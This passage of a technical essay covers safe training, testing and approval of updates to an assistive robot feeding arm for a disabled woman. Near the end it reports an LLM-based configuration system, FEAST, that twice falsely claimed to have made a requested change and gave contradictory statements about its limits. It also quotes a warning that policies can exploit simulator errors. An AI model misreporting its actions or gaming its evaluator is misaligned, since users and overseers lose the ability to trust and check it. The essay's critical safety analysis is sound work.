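Safety limits can also miss brief, severe events. In simulations of robot hands, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026, *MDPO*) found that a policy trained only to limit the total safety violation over an attempt still broke safety rules at individual steps, because a short violation adds little to the total. They added a limit for each step, but their training compares it with the 95th percentile of each attempt's worst moment. Up to one attempt in 20, or three approaches a day for Ruth, could therefore exceed the limit without triggering a correction.

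### Practice in simulation first

Most of the practice should happen in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. But the arm may learn something that works only in the simulator. In one test from *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained without restrictions learned to strike the table hard and trap a ball, using contact physics that real objects don't have.

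Their own method, SCORE, keeps a flow-matching base policy fixed and trains a second network to choose the noise it starts from, which is normally random:

a = π_base(o, z)

Here o is what the robot senses and z is the chosen noise. The arm is therefore largely limited to movements the base policy could already produce, though the main version also adds a small adjustment for precision. Average success on eight real tasks with a multi-fingered hand rose from 37.8% to 89.9% without real-world practice.

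SCORE relies on the base policy's range of movements being safe, which isn't guaranteed. For one task, the team added recordings of deliberate misses and drops, each followed by a recovery. This raised success after practice from 40% to 100%, but it also added bad movements to the policy's range.

The simulator also has to match what is in the room. If a scan of Ruth's kitchen leaves out the cable to her head switch, the fastest path in simulation may run through the cable. SCORE would avoid that path only if the base policy never produced it. The method was also weaker in unfamiliar scenes. With extra cubes on the table, its success rate reached only 56%, and the robot succeeded on only one side of the workspace.

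### Small learned changes to a fixed policy

Some problems appear only when the robot handles real food, such as mashed potato. Like *Dejavu*, residual reinforcement learning (RL) adds small corrections to a fixed policy's actions, but it learns them through practice. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the idea to robots that learned corrections to a conventional controller during assembly work. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used residual RL on a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. The robot's success rate at picking up a woolly ball rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, which took about 15 minutes of robot time. Its success rate at passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts.

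Ankile and colleagues describe the base policy as an implicit safety constraint, because policies trained without it became faster and too aggressive for a real robot. How much it protects depends on the size of the corrections added to its actions. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) reports that a tight limit on these corrections leaves errors unfixed, while a loose one makes learning unstable. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) starts with corrections of zero and penalizes contact force before it reaches the level that triggers the robot's emergency stop.

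This approach assumes that movements close to a safe one are also safe. That is reasonable when the spoon is over a bowl, but a centimeter matters near Ruth's teeth. Small corrections can also add up. If each action moves the spoon relative to its current position, a 2-millimeter correction repeated in the same direction 20 times a second could shift it by 4 centimeters in a second, unless the base policy steers it back.

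The method from Singh and colleagues limits when the learned correction, a_residual, can change the base policy's action:

a = a_base + g · a_residual

The gate g is 1 (open) when the robot seems to be in a situation where a person would soon have stepped in, and 0 otherwise. In the marker task, it was open for only 8.5% of practice time, and it detected only 17 of 36 moments when a person had started correcting. When the gate misses such a moment, the base policy carries on, so the arm does no worse than before. Opening at the wrong moment is riskier, because the arm may experiment where the base policy was doing well.

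The gate learns from the five steps before each correction, which span a quarter of a second at 20 steps a second. If Ruth presses her switch a second late, all five steps come after the mistake, and the gate learns to open too late.

### Filters that check each action

A safety filter could, for example, cap the spoon's speed so that the arm can always stop before it gets too close:

v ≤ (x − x_min) / τ

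Here x is the distance to Ruth's lips, x_min is the closest the spoon may come, and τ is the arm's reaction time. At 10 centimeters, with a minimum of 7 and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the spoon's speed is capped at 15 centimeters a second, ignoring braking distance. The cap preserves the minimum distance only if her head stays still. If a spasm moves her head toward the spoon at 30 centimeters a second, the gap shrinks by 9 centimeters before the arm reacts, leaving 1 centimeter.

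Filters can also learn to predict danger. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji et al., 2025) trained a set of networks in simulation, each to predict one type of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object. The robot watches a person do a household task, considers several movements close to the person's, and makes the one with the lowest predicted risk. If none is safe enough, it reverses its last movement and tries another way.

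Across seven tasks, including loading an oven, the filter reduced the share of unsafe actions during exploration from 14.2% to 0.6%. At that lower rate, an attempt with 50 actions would still have a 26% chance of including an unsafe one if errors were independent. These unsafe actions occurred even though Bahety and colleagues' objective allowed no unsafe states.

The filter covers only the types of failure that someone listed in advance, which don't include Ruth coughing with food in her mouth. Reversing also can't undo some failures, such as a dropped cup.

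Filters also complicate learning. If the policy outputs a speed of 12 centimeters a second, the filter reduces it to 8, and the movement goes well, training should credit the slower movement. Otherwise, the policy will learn that 12 is fine. To avoid this, Singh and colleagues store the movement the robot actually made after the controller applied its limits.

### Predicting a failure and handing over

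A filter that looks only at the next action may react too late. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen over the next few steps. Their system, FARL, adds up the predicted chances of failure:

C_H = Σ γⁱ · P(failure at step t + i), for i from 0 to H

H is the number of steps ahead the model predicts, and γ gives later steps less weight. If C_H is at most the limit ε, the robot carries out its planned action. Otherwise, a separate recovery policy chooses the action. Suppose the model predicts failure chances of 1%, 2% and 5% over the next three steps. With γ = 0.9, C_H is 0.01 + 0.018 + 0.0405, or about 0.069. If ε is 0.05, the recovery policy takes over.

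The team tested FARL on a Franka arm with three tasks: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball without sending it out of bounds. The arm practiced each task 50 times. Compared with the same learning method without protection, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures that required a person to step in. A reduction of that size would lower the 63% chance of harm over 500 attempts to about 24%. Practice also raised FARL's task scores by an average of 11.3%.

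In simulation, FARL reduced failures by only 43.6%. Between 879 and 3,393 attempts per task still included a failure during a million steps of practice.

The world model has to learn what failure looks like, so someone steered the real robot into typical failures by remote control. That is fine for a ball and a wall, but nobody should demonstrate a fork hitting Ruth's teeth. A mannequin could help with positions, but it wouldn't reproduce spasms. If the model doesn't recognize a type of failure, it may predict a low risk, in which case the recovery policy won't take over.

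The recovery policy also has to be safe. Li and colleagues assume it almost always is. Backing away is usually the right response when the robot is near a face, but if Ruth has bitten down on the fork, pulling it back could hurt her.

### Treating an override as a preference

A person can also step in during practice. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store each override as a pair: the action the person took, a_p, and the one the policy had proposed, a_w. Besides learning from rewards, training reduces

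β(s) · (‖a − a_p‖ − ‖a − a_w‖)

which pulls the policy's current action *a* toward the person's choice and away from the rejected one. The weight β(s) depends on the situation. Its target rises when the system estimates that the person's action will earn more reward than the policy's own.

On a Franka arm, the trained policies succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The sandbag success rate fell to 52% when people only moved the robot away from danger instead of guiding it toward the right movement. With the same change, the success rate of a method that copied the interventions more directly fell from 66% to 30%. These results are encouraging for learning from rough corrections, but Mo and colleagues don't report how often anything went wrong during practice.

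The method assumes that the person steps in on time and that their action was better than the robot's. The switch lets Ruth reject the current movement, but the only alternative it offers is stopping, so repeated presses could teach the arm to stay still. At the rates assumed earlier, more than half of her presses would be accidental. The weight may not remove these errors, because its target is about one half when both actions seem equally good.

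### Starting from recorded data

Another way to reduce risky exploration is to learn as much as possible from recordings first. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in October, trains a guide policy on stored data and keeps it fixed while a new policy learns. The system also tracks how much of the cost limit remains in the current attempt:

b_t = d − Σ γʲ · cⱼ, for the steps so far

Here γ can discount later costs, though the main experiments set it to 1. At each step early in an attempt, both policies propose an action, and the system estimates how much cost the rest of the attempt would add after each action. Suppose the limit is 30 and the attempt has already cost 22. If the guide's action would add 10, for a total of 32, and the new policy's action would add 6, for a total of 28, the system chooses the new policy's action. As training continues, the system relies less on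 the guide.

In simulated tasks where two robot hands passed a ball, this method earned more reward than the alternatives and kept costs close to the limit. The guarantee depends on accurate cost estimates. If they can be wrong by up to ε, the expected total cost can exceed the limit by ε, and nobody knows ε for a new kitchen. If both actions would exceed the remaining limit, the system picks the lower-cost one instead of stopping. That may be acceptable when the risk is a strained finger joint, but an arm near Ruth should stop.

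All the learning took place in simulation, and the real arm only ran a finished policy for picking up a cube. The method collected 500,000 steps, or about 6,700 full-length attempts, before the new policy started learning. At 60 attempts a day, that would take Ruth's arm almost four months. The budget check began only after 2,000 rounds of training, so the earliest practice had less protection.

### The person watching the robot

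The real-world experiments also relied on a person, whose work doesn't appear in the success rates. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), for example, an operator stepped in whenever an action looked unsafe or likely to fail.

| Experiment | What the person did | What Ruth could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ankile and colleagues | Judged attempts and reset the scene | Judge some attempts |
| Singh and colleagues | Adjusted the arm with a handheld controller | Press her switch |
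| Bahety and colleagues | Watched for unsafe actions | Watch, and press if she notices in time |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrated failures and recoveries by remote control | Describe what worries her |
| Mo and colleagues | Took control in real time | Press her switch |

None of these papers reports that the supervisor had a motor impairment, and the handheld controllers require a working hand. A researcher can also step back, catch a cup or reach an emergency stop. The robot achieved its low failure rates with someone like that nearby, and it would probably fail more often with Ruth as the only supervisor.

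A remote supervisor can't fully replace that person. If the supervisor takes 0.5 seconds to react and the connection adds 0.3 seconds, a spoon moving at 10 centimeters a second travels 8 centimeters before it stops. That distance is acceptable over an empty table but too far near a face.

### What practice remains defensible

Ruth can't move away and may press her switch too late, so the arm should practice only where it can't reach her or anyone else. A software boundary isn't enough to ensure this, because the fault that causes a bad movement could also misplace the boundary.

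Keeping Ruth out of the arm's reach is hard because the arm is mounted on her wheelchair. The arm could practice when she is in bed and the empty chair is in another room with the door closed, or someone could move the arm to a table stand. Weekdays are a bad time even if she is resting elsewhere, because her husband is out and she may need the arm to get a drink. It would be safer to practice for an hour in the evening, after the carer has helped her into bed and while her husband is home. Outside that hour, the arm should use a fixed, tested policy and not experiment.

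A remote supervisor should watch every session, mainly for spills, stuck objects and people entering the room. The arm should stop by itself if the connection drops. The force stop and speed limits must stay on, set tighter than at meals if the task allows it.

These rules let the arm practice useful skills such as scooping, picking up a cup and putting it down, but not giving Ruth bites or sips or wiping her mouth. The arm could practice the path to a mannequin's face, but that wouldn't show how hard the fork presses on a lip or how Ruth reacts. For bites, sips and wiping, she would have to rely on settings, demonstrations and corrections.

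If the reward rises with the weight of the spoonful, the arm will learn to serve more than Ruth can swallow. The reward should be highest for an amount that she and her therapist have chosen, and lower for anything more or less.

### Resets, breakages and consent

The scene has to be returned to its starting state after each attempt. The 134 attempts with the woolly ball took 15 minutes of robot time, but if each reset took 20 seconds, the whole session would take about an hour. Ruth can't do the resets, and her husband shouldn't have to spend his evenings doing them. Tasks that the arm can reset are a better choice, such as scooping dry rice and tipping it back, or moving a cup from one mark to another and then returning it. For anything harder, the remote supervisor could drive the arm.

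Practice objects should be plastic, blunt and cool, with no glass, knives or hot drinks. If something falls, the session should end or wait for a person, because the arm may otherwise keep practicing on a scene it doesn't recognize. Damage to the arm may be the most serious, because if the arm strains a joint during evening practice, Ruth may not be able to eat breakfast without help. The maker should have a replacement ready and pay for what the arm breaks.

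Ruth should decide whether the arm practices and, if so, on which tasks, with which objects and at what times. To choose freely, she has to be able to refuse without losing meals, repairs or ordinary updates. She also needs the risk stated in a form she can use, such as "a 63% chance of at least one accident over the whole program" rather than "99.8% safe". Her husband and carer should have a say too, since the arm moves and records in rooms they use.

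Agreeing once doesn't cover every later session, so Ruth could confirm each one with a spoken "yes". She should be able to end a session from bed with a switch or a word. Any press of the switch should end the session, even if it might be an accidental press from a spasm, because a mistaken stop loses only some practice time. Restarting should require another spoken "yes", so that a second spasm can't restart the arm.

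## Testing an updated policy before it acts near its user again

After a few evenings of practice, the arm fills its spoon with mashed potato almost every time. But the updated policy has never fed Ruth, and the training that improved its scooping may have changed how it brings the spoon to her mouth, so most of the testing should happen where a mistake can't hurt her.

### Seven steps

The steps below run from harmless tests to real meals. The numbers are illustrative and suit an update to one feeding skill.

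| Step | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the update may change | A list of allowed changes, with limits for everything else | Nobody can say what should stay the same |
| 2. Rerun old tasks on a spare arm in the maker's workshop | No skill is more than 10 points worse | One skill is worse by more than that |
| 3. Run safety cases on the same arm | The arm waits, slows or refuses correctly every time | One wrong response |
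| 4. Test in a simulated copy of the home | No new kind of failure | A collision or spill that the old version avoids |
| 5. Test Ruth's own arm with nobody in reach | 300 approaches within every limit | One breach of a speed or distance limit |
| 6. Test with a stand-in for Ruth | The arm stops or gives way in 60 staged head movements | One push that continues after contact |
| 7. Return to Ruth at reduced speed, with few tasks | 300 approaches without harm, and Ruth is content | Any harmful contact, or Ruth wants the old version back |

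If a version fails because of its training, the repaired version counts as another update and starts again at step 2. Ruth keeps eating with the old version in the meantime.

Under step 1, the potato update may change the angle and depth of the spoon in the bowl. Once the spoon leaves the bowl, its speed, path and stopping point should stay the same. Someone should write these limits down before seeing any results, because once the arm has already come 8 millimeters closer to Ruth's face, it is easy to decide that the change is fine.

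The safety cases in step 3 test whether the robot waits when Ruth's mouth is closed, carries a hot cup around her lap rather than over it, and refuses to put a phone on the stove. They are mixed with ordinary requests for a drink.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a policy fails on a share p of its approaches, and the approaches are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave reasonably open, a formula that *Physical AI* recommends for robot tests:

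p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | What it would mean at 60 approaches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost six failures a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | Three or four a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | One about every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One about every 17 days |
| 65,700 | 0.005% | One a year |

The trials in the last row would take three years of Ruth's meals. Testing can show that half-empty spoons are uncommon, but no practical number of trials can show that the fork almost never hits a tooth. Ruth depends on the force stop and speed limit for that protection, and the update doesn't change either one. Measuring the gap is also more informative than counting clean trials. A gap that averages 7 centimeters and varies by 2 millimeters is safer than one with the same average that varies by a centimeter, even if both produce 300 clean trials.

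A demanding test will also reject some good versions. A policy that fails once in 1,000 approaches has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. The maker can't then run another 300 and report only the set without failures. To allow for one failure, it has to plan for that from the start, and meeting the same 1% limit then takes 473 trials.

All of this assumes independent trials, which is optimistic. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup or operator can make results resemble each other, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, makes the same point about jobs that follow one another in a single run. A rough correction is

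n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of trials per session and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same session. With ten sessions of 30 trials and ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 77, and the limit rises from 1% to 3.9%. More sessions with fewer trials in each would help, as would changing the light, the bowl and the tilt of the chair. The method in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses which camera view, table height and object position to test next, within a budget of 100 real trials.

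### Borrowing evidence from the base policy

The maker may have run the base policy tens of thousands of times before selling the arm, but the updated policy has different weights, so a clean record with cups doesn't show that the new version is safe with them. Changing rooms matters too. Ye and colleagues' best office policy reached 62.5% in a simulation of its own office, but 33.3% and 22.2% on two real tables in an unfamiliar lab.

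Pooling results from many homes doesn't solve this. Suppose 1,000 homes each have their own fitted policy, and each policy passes 30 trials. The 30,000 clean trials suggest that the average failure rate is below 0.01%. But if Ruth's policy failed 5% of the time and the others never failed, the average would be only 0.005%, and her policy would still have a 21% chance of passing its 30 trials.

How much evidence carries over depends on how much of the system still runs unchanged.

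| Change | Evidence that carries over | What needs new trials |
|---|---|---|
| A setting, within its tested range | Nearly all of it | The new value in combination with Ruth's other settings |
| An adapter that only one skill uses | Everything about the other skills | That skill, and whether the system loads the right adapter |
| A shared adapter, or all the weights | Tests of the hardware, force stop and speed limit | Every skill |

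The need to test an updated policy is a good reason to keep the update small. With a separate adapter for scooping, the maker could devote nearly all its trials to scooping.

Where the old evidence is relevant but not conclusive, a maker could give it partial weight. If each of N clean base trials counts as a fraction w of a new one, then n new clean trials give a limit of roughly 3/(n + wN). With N = 3,000 and w = 0.1, 300 new clean trials would count as 600, and the limit would fall to 0.5%. Choosing w is difficult. A maker should base it on a record of how earlier updates of the same kind turned out, and set it to zero if there is no such record.

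### Comparing the old and new versions

Ten attempts at each old skill give only a rough estimate of its success rate. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time and 19 points for one that succeeds 90% of the time. With 100 attempts, these shrink to about 10 and 6 points.

Testers often run a few more trials when a result looks unclear, but with an ordinary statistical test this raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable error rate in advance, then stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. On a real towel-folding task, an early version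 of a policy succeeded in 56% of attempts and a later one in 92%, and STEP needed about 20 attempts with each to tell them apart. In another test, two policies succeeded in 59% and 68% of attempts, and STEP still could not tell them apart after 100 attempts each. If those were the true rates, the tester would have to plan for up to about 500.

That second result is bad news for Ruth, because a 9-point loss in drinking would matter to her and could easily go unnoticed.

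Graded scores help, since a spoon that is 80% full carries more information than the word "success". Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to scores between 0 and 1. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of attempts it becomes

X_new = X_old · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old versions. The method sets ξ, between 0 and 1, before each pair, using only earlier results. If the new version isn't better, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop there and accept the new version as better. Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and the new version always fills the spoon to 0.9 while the old one fills it to 0.5. X then grows by a factor of 1.2 each time and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

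On five real tasks with a budget of 500 attempts, STEP with pass-or-fail results used 376 attempts, and the new method with graded scores used 286. Some comparisons still ended without a decision.

For old skills, the maker needs to show that the new version isn't much worse, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that. The tester can use the formula for this by adding the tolerated loss to each difference. With a tolerated loss of 0.1, ξ = 1 and identical scores every time, X is multiplied by 1.1 with each pair and passes 20 after 32 pairs. Real scores vary, so it would usually take longer.

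The person scoring the attempts should not know which version of the policy is running. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes how a team at Toyota Research Institute does this. The team runs 50 real attempts per task, policy and condition, and randomizes the order of policies for each starting position.

### A simulated copy of the kitchen

Simulation can run hundreds of attempts overnight, so the main question is how well its results match the real arm's. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two-to-five-minute video of a room into a realistic 3D copy with simulated physics. Each new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The team tested policies in six real scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy and task. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. On the LIBERO benchmark,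 nearly all the same policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did badly on the real robot.

These correlations come from comparing weak policies with strong ones. Two versions of Ruth's policy will usually be much closer in performance, and simulation may get a small difference wrong. For two policies in *Splat2Act*, simulation predicted a 17-point gap when the real gap was 6. Jain and colleagues also had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations before the simulated scores matched the real ones well enough to rank the policies. The version that passes such a test is therefore slightly different from the one that would feed Ruth. The simulator also handles soft materials such as mashed potato and lips poorly.

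Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

estimate = (1/N) · Σ fⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average score of N simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real score Y and the simulated score f over n trials that the tester runs both in simulation and on the real robot. Suppose 500 simulated scoops average 80%, and on 50 matched scoops the real arm averages 70% and the simulated arm 78%. The corrected estimate is then 80 − 8 = 72%.

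The method needed 20–25% fewer real trials when matched simulated and real results had correlations of 0.59 and 0.72. It didn't reduce the number of real trials in a test where the correlation was about zero. In that test, the policy did well with most objects and the simulator couldn't predict the remaining variation. An arm that is nearly good enough to feed someone will probably give similar results, with a few failures that simulation can't predict. Beyond a certain point, running more simulations won't help, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the real trials.

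### Learned video models as test kitchens

A world model that generates video from the robot's camera images and planned movements can replace the hand-built simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues tested eight Google DeepMind policies this way and compared the results with more than 1,600 real attempts. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. In *PlayWorld* (2026), the correlation between predicted and real success across 18 policies was 0.88.

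Other models have made tasks look too easy, which is the more dangerous mistake. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both models it compared. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined one model's predictions for 231 failed attempts. The model's predicted value was too optimistic in 71.4% of them and its video in 58.0%. Retraining it to recognize failure lowered these figures to 28.1% and 45.0%. Models probably make this mistake because their training data consists mostly of successes. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a model was given instructions in which the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but it generated a video of a perfect lift.

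A world model can also predict the overall success rate correctly but get the failures wrong. In one case from *WorldFailBench* (2026), which tested seven models, moving a basket made the policy's success rate collapse, but the world model still predicted high success. The maker needs to find failures like this, because the carer may put the tray somewhere new. Running a model quickly also adds errors. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two policies in the wrong order when they generated video in only two steps. The software that scores the videos makes mistakes too. In *RoboWorld* (2026), an automatic judge marked attempts as successful when almost nothing had moved.

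If the policy was trained in a simulator, the maker should test it in a different one. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulator it trains in, and a test in the same simulator would reward it for doing so.

Step 4 is therefore good at finding faults but can't reliably rule them out. A bad result should stop an update, but an update with a good result should still go through the physical tests.

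### What simulation misses about Ruth

None of these tests involved feeding a person. In the closest one, Choromanski and colleagues searched for hazards by using software to edit people and dangerous objects into the robot's camera images. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props. The simulation was valuable because it let the team find a danger without putting anyone at risk.

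These simulated tests are still very different from feeding Ruth dinner. The episodes lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something. Ruth may have a spasm, cough with food in her mouth, or turn to answer her husband when the spoon is a few centimeters away. A simulator could replay head movements that the arm's cameras recorded at earlier meals to test whether the new version backs off in time. But the replayed movements wouldn't respond to the arm, so if the new version's approach made Ruth tense up and caused a spasm, the simulation wouldn't show it. Even in scenes without a person, Peng and colleagues found only partial agreement between simulated and real safety results.

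### Running the new version silently

While the old version feeds Ruth, the new one can receive the same camera images and compute movements without sending them to the motors. This would show how the new version responds to her real face, kitchen and spasms without adding any risk, though nobody seems to have published a test of it on a robot in someone's home.

The log is most useful for checking the list from step 1. After the spoon leaves the bowl, the two versions should plan nearly the same movement, so a difference of 2 centimeters there is worth investigating. Flow-matching policies start from random noise, so the tester should first measure how much the old version's plans vary with the noise, then compare the two versions using the same noise. The log also shows how often the new version would have exceeded the speed limit. Running the new version on a separate computer, or overnight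 on recordings, is safer because sharing a computer could slow down the policy that is feeding Ruth.

Agreement with the old version doesn't show that the new one can complete a bite. Each silent prediction starts from where the old version has brought the spoon, so the new version's mistakes don't carry over into later predictions. Jain and colleagues found that average error on recorded movements predicted real performance poorly. In the towel-folding test, the later version's average error was only 16% lower than the early version's, but its success rate was 36 percentage points higher.

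*RACE* (2026) ranks saved versions of a policy using recorded successes, to choose which versions deserve real tests. In its example, one policy leaves the demonstrated path and breaks a cup, while another is slightly off throughout but still reaches the goal. The method adds up errors in a way meant to distinguish such cases.

### From an empty chair to a real meal

Step 5 uses Ruth's own robot arm, mounted on her empty wheelchair in the kitchen while she is in bed. A printed face on the headrest gives the mouth detector a target. At 50 seconds per approach, including the reset, 300 approaches take a little over four hours, spread over several evenings. They test the real camera mount, lighting and joints, none of which the maker can copy exactly in its workshop.

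The stand-in in step 6 should first be a mannequin with soft lips, a force sensor and a motor that turns and jerks its head. It can lurch toward the fork at 30 centimeters a second, which no volunteer should do. The staged cases should include a head turned to the right, a mouth that closes at the last moment, and a cough just after the food goes in. Even after 60 clean responses, the robot could still fail in about one spasm in 20. A trained volunteer can then sit in the chair, keep their head against the headrest and hold a stop switch. They can describe pressure and discomfort, which the mannequin can't, but their imitation of a spasm may not resemble Ruth's.

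Once the right people have approved it, the new version can feed Ruth a few spoonfuls of soft food at half speed, with her carer close enough to stop the arm. The old version still does the tasks that use the cup and the fork. If the first 20 approaches go well, the new version can do all the spoon feeding for about a week, and then take on the other tasks one at a time.

*Physical AI* points out that changing a robot's control rate changes the system under evaluation. Testing at half speed is therefore a different test, and not simply a safer one, because the spoon spends longer near Ruth's face and a spasm has more time to happen. The 300 clean approaches at half speed don't establish a 1% limit at normal speed, so the count should start again when the speed goes up.

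### Watching for failures after release

Even after 300 approaches without a failure, the arm could still fail once every two days, so it needs a way to detect failures during meals. A failure detector is a small network that computes a failure score at each moment, often from the policy's internal numbers. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which can change during a movement.

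The people who set the threshold choose a false alarm rate α, record the scores of successful attempts, and place the threshold so that at most a share α of new successful attempts should cross it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds only if the new attempts resemble the recorded ones. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold the same way and tests it on unfamiliar tasks, where the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

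At 60 successful approaches a day, limiting the false alarm rate to α = 5% allows up to three false alarms a day and requires at least 19 recorded successes. Lowering α to 1% allows at most about one false alarm every two days, but it requires at least 99 recorded successes, and the higher threshold makes the detector slower or more likely to miss a failure. If one approach in 60 goes wrong and the detector catches 80% of failures, only about one alarm in five would be real at a 5% false alarm rate.

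An update can also make the detector less reliable. *SAFECAST* (2026) trained, calibrated and tested its detector while the policy stayed fixed. If new training changes the policy's internal numbers, a score that used to mean "normal" may no longer mean that. The maker can reset the threshold using the successful approaches from step 5, but those were made to an empty headrest, which doesn't look like Ruth eating. The maker should therefore reset the threshold again after her first week of meals.

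The arm's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm, and *RESCUE* (2026) argues for testing the two together. If the arm is over the bowl, it can stop and try again, and a false alarm delays the meal by a few seconds. It should back away if it is near Ruth's lips. If the fork is already in her mouth, the arm should hold still but give way if she moves.

If the threshold allows three false alarms a day and the arm raises ten, either the policy is failing more often or Ruth's meals no longer resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In either case, the arm should go back to the old version until someone finds out why.

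## Who approves an update and who can undo it

The potato update passed its tests with 300 clean approaches, but it could still fail about once every two days. Someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable before the robot uses the update to feed Ruth. Several people could make that decision, and they know different things.

| Who | What they can see | What they can judge | Their interest | How their check fails |
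|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test results, logs and both versions | Whether old skills and safety limits held up | Releasing updates quickly and cheaply | Good average scores hide a problem that only Ruth has |
| Remote operator | Camera images during a session | Spills, stuck objects, odd movements | Keeping the maker, their employer, happy | They can't feel how hard the fork presses |
| Occupational therapist | Ruth's posture and movement during a visit | Whether a movement suits her body | Her health, and avoiding blame for an injury | They visit on a good morning |
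| Carer | Breakfast and the evening meal | Whether food arrives and she looks comfortable | An easier shift | They approve whatever saves time |
| Independent tester | The maker's records and a test arm | Whether the maker's claims hold up | Their reputation, but also fees from the maker | They test a copy, in a different kitchen |
| Ruth | Every approach, and how it feels | Whether she wants it | Eating comfortably and when she likes | She can't detect a rare fault, and may accept a bad version because she needs to eat |

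The maker must approve any change to the weights, because only the maker can compare the old and new versions on every existing skill. The user must approve any change she would notice. An independent tester can't visit every home for every update, but could recheck a random sample. If 60 randomly chosen updates all pass, probably no more than about 5% of the maker's updates are faulty.

These people will sometimes disagree. If Ruth wants the fork closer than her therapist advises, and the distance is within the range the maker has tested, the choice should be hers. Outside that range, the maker can refuse until someone has tested the distance she wants. When the FEAST experimenters lowered a distance limit during a meal, the team that built the system also approved the exception on the spot, which is a poor model for a product.

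### An occupational therapist tries FEAST

Jenamani and colleagues also tested FEAST with an occupational therapist who hadn't helped develop it. After reading the manual and having a training meal, the therapist wrote ten scenarios about imagined users, such as someone who can't open their mouth wide or whose companion is hidden behind the robot's arm. In each one, the therapist started from the default settings and asked FEAST for changes.

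Personalizing the robot took 13 change requests and two questions to the system, and the experimenters intervened twice. On average, the therapist rated the ability to personalize the robot 5 out of 5 and ease 4.6. The therapist preferred the personalized version in all ten scenarios.

Two of the scenarios are more informative than the ratings. In one, the therapist wanted the robot to start each bite without waiting for an open mouth. FEAST twice reported making the change, but it had misinterpreted the request as one to remove a confirmation page. The therapist then asked whether an open mouth was still required, learned that it was, and succeeded on the third request. In the other, FEAST rejected a request to bring the mouth wiper within 3 centimeters of the face, citing its safety limits. It then said the closest possible distance was 15 centimeters, although it had reported setting wipes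 to 7 centimeters during the home meals. Either the limit had changed or one of the statements was wrong.

The test shows that a clinician new to the system can adjust it and catch a false report by asking a follow-up question. It provides little evidence about safety. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes the test as "validating the system's adaptability and safety", but none of the three rating questions concerned safety, and the refused request is only one example of a limit working. The preference for the personalized version is unsurprising, since the therapist had written each scenario around something that needed changing.

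The test used only one therapist, who was imagining the users' disabilities. Each scenario started from the defaults, so the test didn't cover risky combinations of settings built up over several meals. FEAST changed only settings and steps, so the result doesn't show whether a therapist could judge new weights. Ruth's therapist could watch the new version move and say whether it suits her neck, but would have to rely on the maker's tests for movements it didn't make during the visit.

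### Matching approval to the change

A user doesn't need permission to change a setting within its tested range, unless the change removes a protection. When Ruth says "left" at dinner, the spoon should switch sides at the next bite, because the maker has tested both sides. Turning off the open-mouth signal would remove a protection, so her therapist should agree first.

The carer is in a hurry and speeds up the spoon four mornings in a row, so the system proposes storing fast breakfasts as one of Ruth's preferences. Only Ruth should be able to confirm that preference. The arm should ask her when the carer isn't in the room, because she depends on the carer and may not want to contradict them.

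The maker offers a new skill, a tested routine for wiping Ruth's mouth. The maker vouches for the force limit, and the therapist checks whether a touch on the cheek sets off Ruth's spasms. Ruth decides after a trial with the carer beside her. If any of the three says no, the carer keeps wiping her mouth.

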